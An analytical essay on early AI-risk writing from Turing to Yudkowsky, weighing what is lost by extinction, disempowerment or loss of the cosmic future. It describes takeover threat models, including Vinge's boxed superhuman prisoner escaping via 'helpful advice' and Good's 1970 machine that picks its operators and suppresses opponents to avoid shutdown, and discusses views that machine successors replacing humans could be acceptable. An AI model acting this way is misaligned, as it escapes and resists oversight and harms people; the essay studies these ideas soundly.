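# Cosmic stakes and human survival in the founding texts on AI risk

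## What could be lost, and how to tell which loss an argument needs

Since the early 1950s, a number of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have warned that machines might one day far outdo people at almost every intellectual task, and that people might then lose control of their future or die out. Such a machine is usually called a superintelligence. These writers agree fairly well about the danger but much less about why it matters. Some are concerned about the billions of people who would die. Others think the worst loss would be the end of humankind itself, or of a civilization that might have spread through the galaxies. This difference matters in practice because a reader who doesn't care about settling other galaxies needs to know whether the warnings still apply.

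### The factual half and the value half

An argument about AI risk combines a prediction with a value judgment. The prediction is that machines may become more capable than people and may not do what people want. The value judgment concerns why that would be bad, and how bad. A person can accept either without the other. For example, someone may regard extinction as the worst thing that could happen and still think that no machine will come close to causing it.

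Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a recent version of the factual half with very little ethics. Their claims are conditional. If a system is highly capable, acts on its own over long stretches, has access to outside tools and works under weak safeguards, it may seek more resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action. These could all help it finish its task, even though none of them is its goal. The system need not be conscious or hostile. Harmful human use, careless organizations and competition between developers can each lead to disaster too.

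People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some of them might adapt to almost anything. According to the same paper, anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why the damage spreads, why attempts to stop it fail, and why no group survives and recovers. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. Popular accounts tend to skip this explanation. The demand for it seems fair, and appeals to the size of the future don't meet it, because the number of people who might live in a million years has no bearing on whether a machine can kill the people alive now.

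### Present lives, humankind and the stars

Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that although a disaster that killed everyone would be horrific, billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that others will outlive them, and it is not obvious what that is worth. Three quite different things might be at stake.

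One possible loss is the lives of people now alive. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, roughly estimated the size of this loss without counting future generations. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If they had all died at once, they would have lost about 32.5 years each on average, or 247 billion years of life in total.

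Another thing that could be lost is the continuation of humankind, with its sciences, arts and shared history. In *On the survival of humanity*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2020) argues that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that the right response to that value is to try to sustain humanity.

The remaining stake is the cosmic future. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined machines that travel to other planets, build factories there and launch copies of themselves, creating a sphere of technology that expands from Earth at a good fraction of the speed of light. Writers on the subject use the term "cosmic endowment" for the matter and energy that such a civilization could reach and use.

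How much the cosmic future matters depends on a dispute in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with bringing people into existence. A person-affecting view judges an outcome by what it does to people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, so someone who never comes into existence has lost nothing. An impersonal view counts everyone equally, including people whose existence depends on what we choose, so creating happy lives has value. In Lewis's sketch of the best-known impersonal view, the total view, giving a new person fifty happy years is just as good as adding fifty happy years to the life of someone who already exists. On this view, a future with enormous numbers of happy people outweighs everything that could happen to the present generation.

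Frick's position shows that someone can set aside the number of possible future lives and still care about more than the people now alive. He discusses a case, which Finneron-Burns retells in *‘Humanity’*, where many trillions of people live all at once and then die out, or the same number live one generation after another over a very long history. If the only reason to avoid extinction were to have more happy lives, neither outcome would be better than the other. Anyone who prefers the long history cares about humankind continuing, apart from how many people ever live.

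Frick holds that one can cherish a thing without wanting more of it, as with the Great Sphinx. Finneron-Burns objects that the Sphinx lasts but people die, so humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees keep growing. I think the comparison clarifies Frick's view rather than refuting it. Anyone who wants humanity to continue must want some future people to exist, and so does not hold a purely person-affecting view. But wanting enough people for humanity to continue is much weaker than wanting as many as the universe has room for.

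### Where human extinction and existential risk come apart

Human extinction means the death of all human beings, even if machines or other successors survive. By contrast, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or severely and permanently reduce its potential. That definition does not use the word "human", and a thinking machine built on Earth is arguably Earth-originating intelligent life.

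If humans died out and flourishing machines remained, everyone now alive would be lost, and so would humankind, but the cosmic future could be intact. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that if another kind of being, such as artificial intelligence, replaced *Homo sapiens*, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the newcomers had the intelligence and capacity for feeling that made humans special. She adds that even machines without feelings might be enough if they went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

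*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, considers a person whose sole aim is that civilization of human origin should survive in some form. That aim gives no reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because machines that killed every human would continue that civilization. Concern for the far future can therefore either strengthen or weaken the case for protecting humans.

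Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligence that takes over, produces a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. This is an existential catastrophe even though humans have not gone extinct. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, make a similar point without AI. In their example, an inescapable totalitarian regime rules the Earth for thousands of years, until a volcanic eruption ruins agriculture and the last humans die. Most of the loss came with the regime, before the eruption caused extinction.

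Disempowerment can happen gradually, and it can eventually lead to deaths. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, while markets stop supplying what people need because other business is more profitable. In the extreme case, people struggle to meet basic needs even as the world gets richer.

| What happens | Human extinction? | Existential catastrophe, on Bostrom's definition? |
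|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone and create nothing of value | Yes | Yes |
| Machines kill everyone and flourish | Yes | Arguably not |
| Humans survive without power, and the future has little value | No | Yes |
| Humans survive without power, and machines flourish | No | Arguably not |

People will disagree most about the bottom row. Sienicki and Sienicki list permanent disempowerment as a separate extreme endpoint, even if humans survive in material comfort, but on the total view it might be a very good outcome.

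Loose wording hides these differences. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI causes human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. We can't tell from this answer how much of the 5% is for outcomes in which people die. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend using the term "extinction risk" when that is the intended meaning, because everyone understands it.

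### Removing the cosmic passage

Many texts on AI risk appeal to several of these stakes, sometimes within a page. There is a simple way to find out how much the cosmic one contributes: strike out the passages about galaxies and trillions of future people, and see what still follows. If a conclusion loses its support, the passage was a necessary premise for it. The answer depends on the conclusion, and three of them need separating:

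- (a) AI could kill or disempower humanity.
- (b) Preventing this deserves serious effort.
- (c) Preventing this outranks every other cause, or justifies delaying AI for almost any length of time.

Since (a) is a factual claim, it can never depend on a passage about cosmic stakes. Both (b) and (c) are claims about value, but (c) is much stronger because it ranks one cause above all others.

The removal test shows what an argument needs, but not why its author wrote it or which page persuaded readers. An author may care most about the galaxies and still make an argument that holds without them. Only cosmic claims should be removed. A sentence about our grandchildren or the end of human history should stay, because it concerns the future without being cosmic.

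### What 82 million lives can support

Suppose a measure cuts the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion, so the measure saves one percent of that, or 82 million lives, in expectation. In 99 cases out of 100 the measure makes no difference, and in the remaining case it saves everybody.

US Census Bureau estimates in the Jamaica Gleaner's *World population at 8.09 billion today after 71 million increase in 2024* (2025) imply two deaths a second, or about 63 million a year. The measure is therefore worth about as much as preventing every death worldwide for sixteen months. This assumes that the danger is near. If it is eighty years away, most people now alive will have died of something else by then, so their share of the benefit shrinks.

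The figure of 82 million cannot support (a), because it was calculated on the assumption that there is a risk to reduce. Only the factual half of the argument can establish that the risk exists.

Shulman and Thornley argue that the benefit to people alive today is enough to justify large spending on preventing catastrophes, and they use the cost-benefit methods that US agencies already use. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that costs less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by only 0.1 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, and after a steep discount for the ten-year wait, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion,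 goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if future generations are given no weight.

The weakest part of the argument is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement and not a measurement. For AI, though, the margin for error is wide. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and at their rates that spending breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. A more serious problem is that the method counts only deaths. It doesn't cover an outcome where humans live on in comfort without power, so for that outcome (b) has to rest on something else, such as people's interest in governing themselves.

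Counting only present lives gives much weaker support for (c). The blog post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* compares causes by the cost of saving one life, counting only people now alive. For AI, it assumes that spending $100 million a year for thirty years would lower a 10% risk to 9.9%. That is $3 billion for 8 million expected lives, or $375 each, against $4,500 for global health work such as bed nets and the equivalent of $450 for animal welfare. AI is cheapest on these figures, but the post considers such estimates too uncertain for a tenfold or even hundredfold gap to settle a ranking. One commenter guessed that further donations would do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion dollars, which could reverse the order. A very long delay would also require people now alive to give up benefits that would arrive only after they died.

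Someone who values the continuation of humankind for its own sake could still coherently put its survival first without counting any future lives. But valuing survival for its own sake doesn't determine its value relative to other things, so this position offers little help in deciding how many present lives, or years of delay, a small cut in the risk is worth.

If the cosmic future counts, even a hundredfold error in the price of a life hardly matters. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of 10²⁴ expected future lives. One percent of that is 10²², more than a hundred trillion times the 82 million people who make up one percent of today's population. Shulman and Thornley object that the argument then goes too far. They say it would require governments to cut pensions and medical care,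 or pay researchers large salaries to do something else, for tiny reductions in risk, and that no democracy would keep doing this.

Even the full 10²⁴ does not establish (c) by itself. Alexandrie and Eden accept the total view and a vast future but deny that preventing extinction is the uniquely best use of resources. If a war killed half the world's people and destroyed half its capital, under standard models of fertility the survivors would have no reason to have more children than before, so population could stay at half its former path permanently. Preventing that war would therefore protect the far future too. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds a case in which reducing extinction risk does harm. A world government would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to zero but make the whole future 5% less valuable, so the expected value of the future would fall from 99% of what it could be to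 95%.

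## Turing, Good and Vinge: the first warnings, 1951 to 1993

The earliest warnings about superhuman machines contain no estimates of how many people might one day live. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave his in the final paragraph of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), which is mostly about how a schoolmaster might educate a machine. If such machines were possible, he expected them to overtake "our feeble powers" before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people would therefore have to expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

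Turing did not say what would happen to people after that, or even whether it would be bad. He predicted opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, since trying to keep up with the machines would give them plenty to do. In another warning from 1951, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing thought that even if people stayed in charge by cutting the machines' electricity whenever it mattered, they would "as a species, feel greatly humbled". People could lose standing in this way without losing control or their lives. Butler had been more hostile to machines in an 1863 article, which lukeprog (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject. He predicted that humans would become "the inferior race" and called for war to the death against every machine.

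### The intelligence explosion and its proviso

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, wrote openly about human extinction. His *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) is mainly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, but on the last page he imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better machine. There would then be an "explosion". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

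Good also worried about how suddenly this might happen. He suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared some critical size, so the world might go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He especially valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

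Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the explosion its full name and a more careful argument. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines still.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
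5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a further assumption. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, machines could go on designing better machines while the gains shrank towards nothing, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong.

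Good also had to explain why anyone would build the first such machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, in a passage Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that if a machine could match ordinary human ability, it was "fairly probable" that it could reach ultraintelligence for twice the money. It's hard to see where the factor of two comes from.

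The proviso in the last step affects only whether people can rely on machines after the explosion, not whether the explosion happens. It requires more than obedience, because the machine must tell people how to control it. This suggests that people won't know how to control the machine when they build it. They would then have to trust its instructions before they had any independent means of controlling it.

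Barrat complains that writers who quote this paragraph almost always leave out the proviso. Gray (2023), for example, ends the quotation at "need ever make" in *The human era is ending*. Leaving it out makes Good look more confident in 1965 than he was, and so makes his later change of mind look bigger.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He then went straight to how one might design the machine, without saying what threatened man's survival.

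Barrat thinks the answer is the Cold War. On his reading, Good believed humanity faced so many difficult problems, including the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could save it, and he had already seen machines help defeat Germany. The dates fit this reading, since a footnote in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* traces the paper to talks Good gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and January 1963. Good's *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) also mentions a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerized cooperation between countries. This evidence is circumstantial, but Good himself later connected the sentence with the Cold War.

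In 1998, Good wrote a short autobiography for a computing award, which Barrat came across after Good's death. Writing in the third person, Good recalled that the opening sentence of his 1965 paper dated from the Cold War and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over".

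In both years, Good cared about whether humankind would survive. Someone with that concern could favor haste or caution, depending on the probabilities. Suppose that a safe ultraintelligent machine would end the danger of nuclear war. Suppose also that a machine built today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, that ten years of preparation would reduce this to 10%, and that war has a 30% chance of destroying humanity during those ten years. Building now gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. Waiting gives it 63% (0.7 × 0.9), since humanity must survive both the war risk and the machine risk. If the risk of war is 5% instead, waiting gives about 86% and becomes the better choice.

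That may partly explain what happened to Good's view when the Cold War ended, but the reason he gave was competition between countries. In the 1960s, if Barrat is right, international rivalry was one of the dangers the machine was supposed to reduce. By 1998 Good thought rivalry would stop anyone from holding the machine back. Others had seen this much earlier. lukeprog quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that the major nations would have to hand their government over to machines or be dominated by nations that already had. If so, the Cold War gave people a reason to want the machine and also a reason to expect that nobody would be careful with it.

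Good recognized the danger long before his old age. He wrote about extermination in 1959, and in 1970 he explained why an off switch might not work. In the passage that lukeprog reproduces, the machine recommends its own operators, choosing older men who don't worry about losing their jobs, and sees that they are well paid. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good wanted an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. By 1998 he expected an outcome he had long considered possible, and he no longer had a remedy to offer.

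### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop or contain it

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, shared this pessimism about competition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such intelligence might come from computers, from large networks "waking up", from close links between people and computers, or from biology. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the world would stop working then.

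Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. Machines might be unable to think, or single neurons might do so much computing that the hardware of 1993 was ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. But if the Singularity was possible, he thought it would happen even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

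The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Within some years of subjective time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Vinge called this kind of mind, ordinary except for its speed, weak superhumanity. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's, and a thousand years of living as a dog might never produce one human insight.

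The thought experiment is good evidence that a clever prisoner could escape, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to. People who are locked up usually do, but a machine might not unless escaping would help it achieve something else.

Drexler's other method was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. But countries could accept that loss of ability if they could make and enforce an agreement to use only the safer machines. Vinge's case against rules therefore depends, like his case against prevention, on his claim that competition can't be restrained. He supported that claim with an observation about incentives and did not look at any case in which countries had tried to limit a technology.

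### What might be worse than extinction

Vinge then asked how bad the post-human era could be. "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility", he wrote, but it "may not be the scariest". He compared the possibilities to the different ways people treat animals. He considered some of the cruder physical abuses implausible, and his examples are closer to the use of working animals than to slaughter. He wrote that a world run by superhuman minds would still have uses for human-level intelligence, in the controls of machines or in the lower functions of larger minds. Some of these human-level minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that in our time would put them in a mental hospital, and they might be the nearest thing left to humans.

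Vinge had already written that Good's ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. One hope was a rule he remembered from Good, though he couldn't find the source: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party would gain by following it.

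This fear doesn't fit neatly under human extinction or disempowerment, because the victims need not be human. They might be minds that nobody has created yet, and someone with a strictly person-affecting view could be indifferent to their fate. Vinge was therefore asking his readers to care about more than the present generation, but the harm he described would be just as real on one planet as across a galaxy.

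Vinge looked for a better route in "intelligence amplification", the use of computers and networks to increase people's abilities. He expected this to be much easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. His suggestions ranged from teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments to direct connections between nerves and silicon. The best outcome he could ask for was that humans would become their own successors and treat kindly those who chose to remain as they were.

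Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would offer clearly safer approaches, but in the end he was sure only that it might give people more options. Amplifying individuals could create a sinister elite. Humans also carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. Even if everything went well, a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing, and might end up with little fellow feeling for the person it had once been. He finally judged the new era too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", yet he had relied on ordinary ideas of good and evil when he said earlier that it could be "pretty bad".

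### Striking out the galaxies

These warnings would be almost unchanged without their cosmic passages. Turing's have none. Vinge mentions galactic empires once, while describing the difficulties of science fiction writers. These writers could once set their wildest ideas millions of years in the future, but now they met "an opaque wall" much sooner. Galactic empires had once seemed a subject for post-humans, and "Now, sadly, even interplanetary ones are." Vinge is complaining that human authors can no longer imagine such a future, and he doesn't count the loss of the empires themselves as a reason to fear the Singularity. In his account of the best outcome, he also speculates that people might live for as long as they can make the universe last, but the dangers he describes don't depend on this.

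All three writers thought that machines could take control from humanity. Good and Vinge also thought that something should be done about it, although Vinge had given up on prevention and hoped only to influence how the change began. None of them argued that reducing the danger mattered more than every other cause, or that it justified a very long delay. Good made the boldest claim about priorities in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, as a reason to build the machine early.

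The hardest case for the test is a passage from Good's 1970 article, which lukeprog quotes. Good imagined that humans became redundant and died out while the machines carried on a complex society of their own. If machines could not be conscious, he thought, all this would be pointless, because nobody would be there to take an interest. He gave such a world a utility of zero, which he said was preferable to the negative utility of many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

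This impersonal way of judging outcomes allows human extinction to be better than some ways of surviving. A reader who accepted it might go on to count extinction as the loss of all the happiness that a galaxy full of people could have. Good compared the empty world only with societies that had already existed on Earth.

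## Machines as humanity's successors in singularity writing, 1988 to 2005

Good had given a world of unconscious machines a value of zero. Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics program at Carnegie Mellon University, believed that the machines would become conscious, so he could regard much the same future as a success. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that people faced "not oblivion" but a "postbiological" world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

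### Moravec's two inheritances

Moravec started from the fact that people inherit culture as well as genes. Culture evolves much faster, but it still needs human beings to sustain it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover" and saw little to mourn in the loss of the genes. He pointed out that a person's genes usually survive in relatives, while many "hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us".

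In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Moravec admitted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but he still argued for building them quickly. He thought something would eventually destroy a culture that stays small, perhaps a virus, an asteroid, the expansion of the sun or a black hole that swallows the galaxy. Larger disasters are rarer, and a larger culture can withstand more of them, so he concluded that a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

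The mathematics is sound. If the risk of destruction stays at 10% a century, a culture has about a 35% chance of lasting ten centuries and no chance of lasting forever. If it starts at 10% and halves every century, the chance of lasting forever is about 81%. But this doesn't show that anyone should hurry. Nobody will have to leave Earth because of the sun for billions of years. A virus or an asteroid could come much sooner, but people can prepare for those without giving way to machines. Moravec was also writing about the survival of "our culture", and someone who cares mainly about people may not want to save the culture by replacing people with machines.

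Moravec described the replacement more bluntly in his 1999 book *Robot*, in a passage that Joy (2000) quotes in *Why the future doesn't need us*. North and South America were still separate ten million years ago. After a land bridge rose between them, northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years. Moravec thought robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market, because robot industries would bid against each other for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Governments could tax the robots and support people in style, "perhaps for a long while". *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar forecast and regards it as a catastrophe.

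Moravec's comparisons are inconsistent. In a 1995 interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children does. But he also compared robots to the northern mammals that displaced the marsupials, and those mammals were not the marsupials' children. Children are a comfort partly because their parents are going to die anyway. If robots price people out of food and land, the robots cause those deaths, and it's hard to see why calling them children should console anyone.

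### Kurzweil and the merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered a gentler version in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which, as Joy describes it, people gain near immortality by becoming one with robotic technology. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had earlier imagined replacing body parts and augmenting brains in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), as well as creating "mind children" that would think a million times faster than people. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the Singularity at about 2045 and added a final stage in which intelligence spreads from Earth and fills the universe. He thought the resulting civilization would still be human, because he saw the drive to go beyond one's limits as what makes people human.

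If Kurzweil was right, many of the people now alive would benefit. Someone with a person-affecting view could welcome the merger with machines without caring about the rest of the universe. The computer designer Danny Hillis said he was fond of his body but would "take" a body of silicon if it let him live to 200.

That bargain is good only if the mind in the silicon body is still Hillis. Joy doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human, and thought that "the robots would in no sense be our children". The philosopher John Searle had argued against Kurzweil that robots could not be conscious. When Joy took his worries to Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Perhaps they would, but people could get used to the changes without surviving them. Kurzweil's account of what makes us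 human doesn't settle the question either, since a machine with no feelings could also keep pushing past its limits.

### Joy's case for giving up some research

Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, took the predictions of Kurzweil and Moravec seriously enough to be frightened by them. The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled him most described people gradually losing control by letting machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until society depends on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". On the next page, Joy learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

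Joy's own argument was mainly that robots, engineered germs and microscopic machines might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Small groups might also be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, while nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more. Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving, though he added that people had always accused him of optimism.

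Joy did not base his case on a cosmic future, and he rejected space as an escape route. A speaker at the panel discussion *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* quoted the space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who had called Earth a cradle that people can't live in forever. Joy considered a plan to leave quickly by sending self-copying probes from star to star. He asked who would take responsibility for those left behind, "most of us, after all", and thought those who left would probably take their problems with them.

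Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Vinge had claimed, without examining any attempt at relinquishment, that competition makes it impossible. Joy cited the United States, which gave up biological weapons without preconditions because such weapons are hard to develop but easy for others to copy. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed.

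The example shows that a powerful country can give up a technology while it has rivals, but the rivals may not do the same. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty and secretly ran a huge biological weapons program. Joy also recognized that robots and genetic engineering promise enormous profits, so inspectors would have to watch companies on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published that May, called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject.

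### Yudkowsky's change of mind

As a teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence built as soon as possible, though he later became one of the best-known opponents of building it. Yudkowsky (1996), announcing his essay *Staring Into The Singularity*, offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life: Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The announcement is more reliable evidence of his views that year than the essay, because a commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version of the essay older than one updated in 2000.

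Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) said explicitly in a mailing-list post that human survival was not his highest goal. He called the Singularity his "root supergoal" and said that people who put their own survival first were embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings". "What matters is that the intelligence exist", he wrote, and after that he had "handed over the responsibility".

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) held that moral questions have true answers. He argued that a mind that keeps rewriting itself will drop arbitrary goals, because nothing supports them, and keep the true ones, so it would end up pursuing the real good. He didn't assume that this good included people, and conceded that it "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". Humanity's fate depended on whether superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would value us, and whether they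 would upgrade us by force. He said he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers.

Yudkowsky also had a practical argument for speed, which a reader who cared only about the people then alive could have accepted without his theory of morality. Den Otter's *Re* (1999) quotes a message in which he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Without some kind of transhuman intelligence very soon, he wrote, "we're dead meat". He described the altruistic argument as a supplement to this practical one.

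By the turn of the century, Yudkowsky was writing much more about what people stood to gain. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) still wanted to serve "the ultimate good", but he hoped it would turn out to be "endless growth for every human being". In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000, revised April 2001) pointed out that 150,000 people die every day and said he wanted his four living grandparents to see the Singularity. Yet the same text allows for a "Shiva-Singularity", in which superintelligence is certain to exterminate everyone. He thought all of humanity might share even that goal, because "dying in the creation of something better" was less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. But when people die of old age, others live on after them, which would not be true here.

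Like Joy, Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology might destroy humanity, but he opposed banning it because he thought a ban would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. He argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Human survival was the main stake for Joy and an important one for Yudkowsky, so they disagreed here largely about whether restraint could work.

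Yudkowsky's position changed as he relied less on intelligence alone to produce goodness. In 1998 he had rated it "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences would keep goals that humans had programmed into them, and warned that this was dangerous and "must not be tried". Three years later he was working on something very like this in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which described the design of an AI that would be benevolent towards people. In the revised *Principles*, written partway through this change, he recalled having once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness.

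In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine should do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were". One of his stated aims was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. This doesn't rule out a posthuman future, because people might want one after thinking it over. But the choice would depend on what people would want, whereas in the 1998 view a superintelligence could have settled the matter by discovering that humanity had no place in the ultimate good.

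### De Garis and the war over succession

In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who had tried to build artificial brains, predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil wrote as though most people would come to accept what was happening. Those he called Cosmists would build artilects even at the risk of human extinction, because they would see building them as the greatest thing our species could do. The Terrans would go to war to stop them. De Garis thought the war might kill billions, and although he was torn, he leaned towards the Cosmists.

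Without the grandeur of the artilects and what they might do in the universe, the Cosmists would have almost no reason to accept a risk of killing everyone. The Terrans' position would still hold, because it requires only the wish to stay alive and to have human descendants.

### Would the successors carry on what matters?

Anyone who calls the end of biological humanity a success has to believe that whatever is valuable about people would continue in the machines, since outcompeting people would not be enough. In a passage that Joy quotes, Drexler made this point about runaway microscopic replicators, which would not become valuable by outcompeting all other life.

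The evidence for continuity between humans and machines was weak. Moravec saw "the beginnings of awareness" in the internal models that robots use to represent the world, and believed this would grow into consciousness like ours. He had a better reason to expect machines to inherit human knowledge, since humans would build them. But a machine can have all of human knowledge without caring about anything people care about. In Moravec's *The Universal Robot*, robots start out as "perfect slaves" that take over unpleasant work, which doesn't require them to love music or their friends.

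If robot industries compete hard enough to price humans out of existence, as Moravec argues, the same competition will put pressure on any robot that spends energy on things that don't help it compete. Friendship and play might survive if they proved useful, but Moravec's argument gives no assurance that they would. Yudkowsky's early theory avoids this problem because his superintelligence would pursue the true good whatever the competition. But the theory assumes that such a good exists and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be moved by it. He argued for the second assumption at length but never tested it, and within a few years he had stopped relying on it.

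Someone who takes an impersonal view might still want to go ahead despite these doubts, because so much value is at stake. Suppose that a human future in our solar system is worth 1 unit, a galaxy full of flourishing machines is worth a million, and a galaxy of machines without feelings is worth nothing. A 1% chance that the machines will flourish is then worth 10,000 units, so on the total view humans should hand over. But if humans could safely spend a thousand years on research that raised the chance to 50%, the expected value would rise to 500,000 units, a gain far larger than the likely loss from the delay. Cosmic stakes can therefore favor replacing humans and still be a strong reason to wait. These writers often gave more personal reasons for hurrying, such as Yudkowsky's concern for his grandparents.

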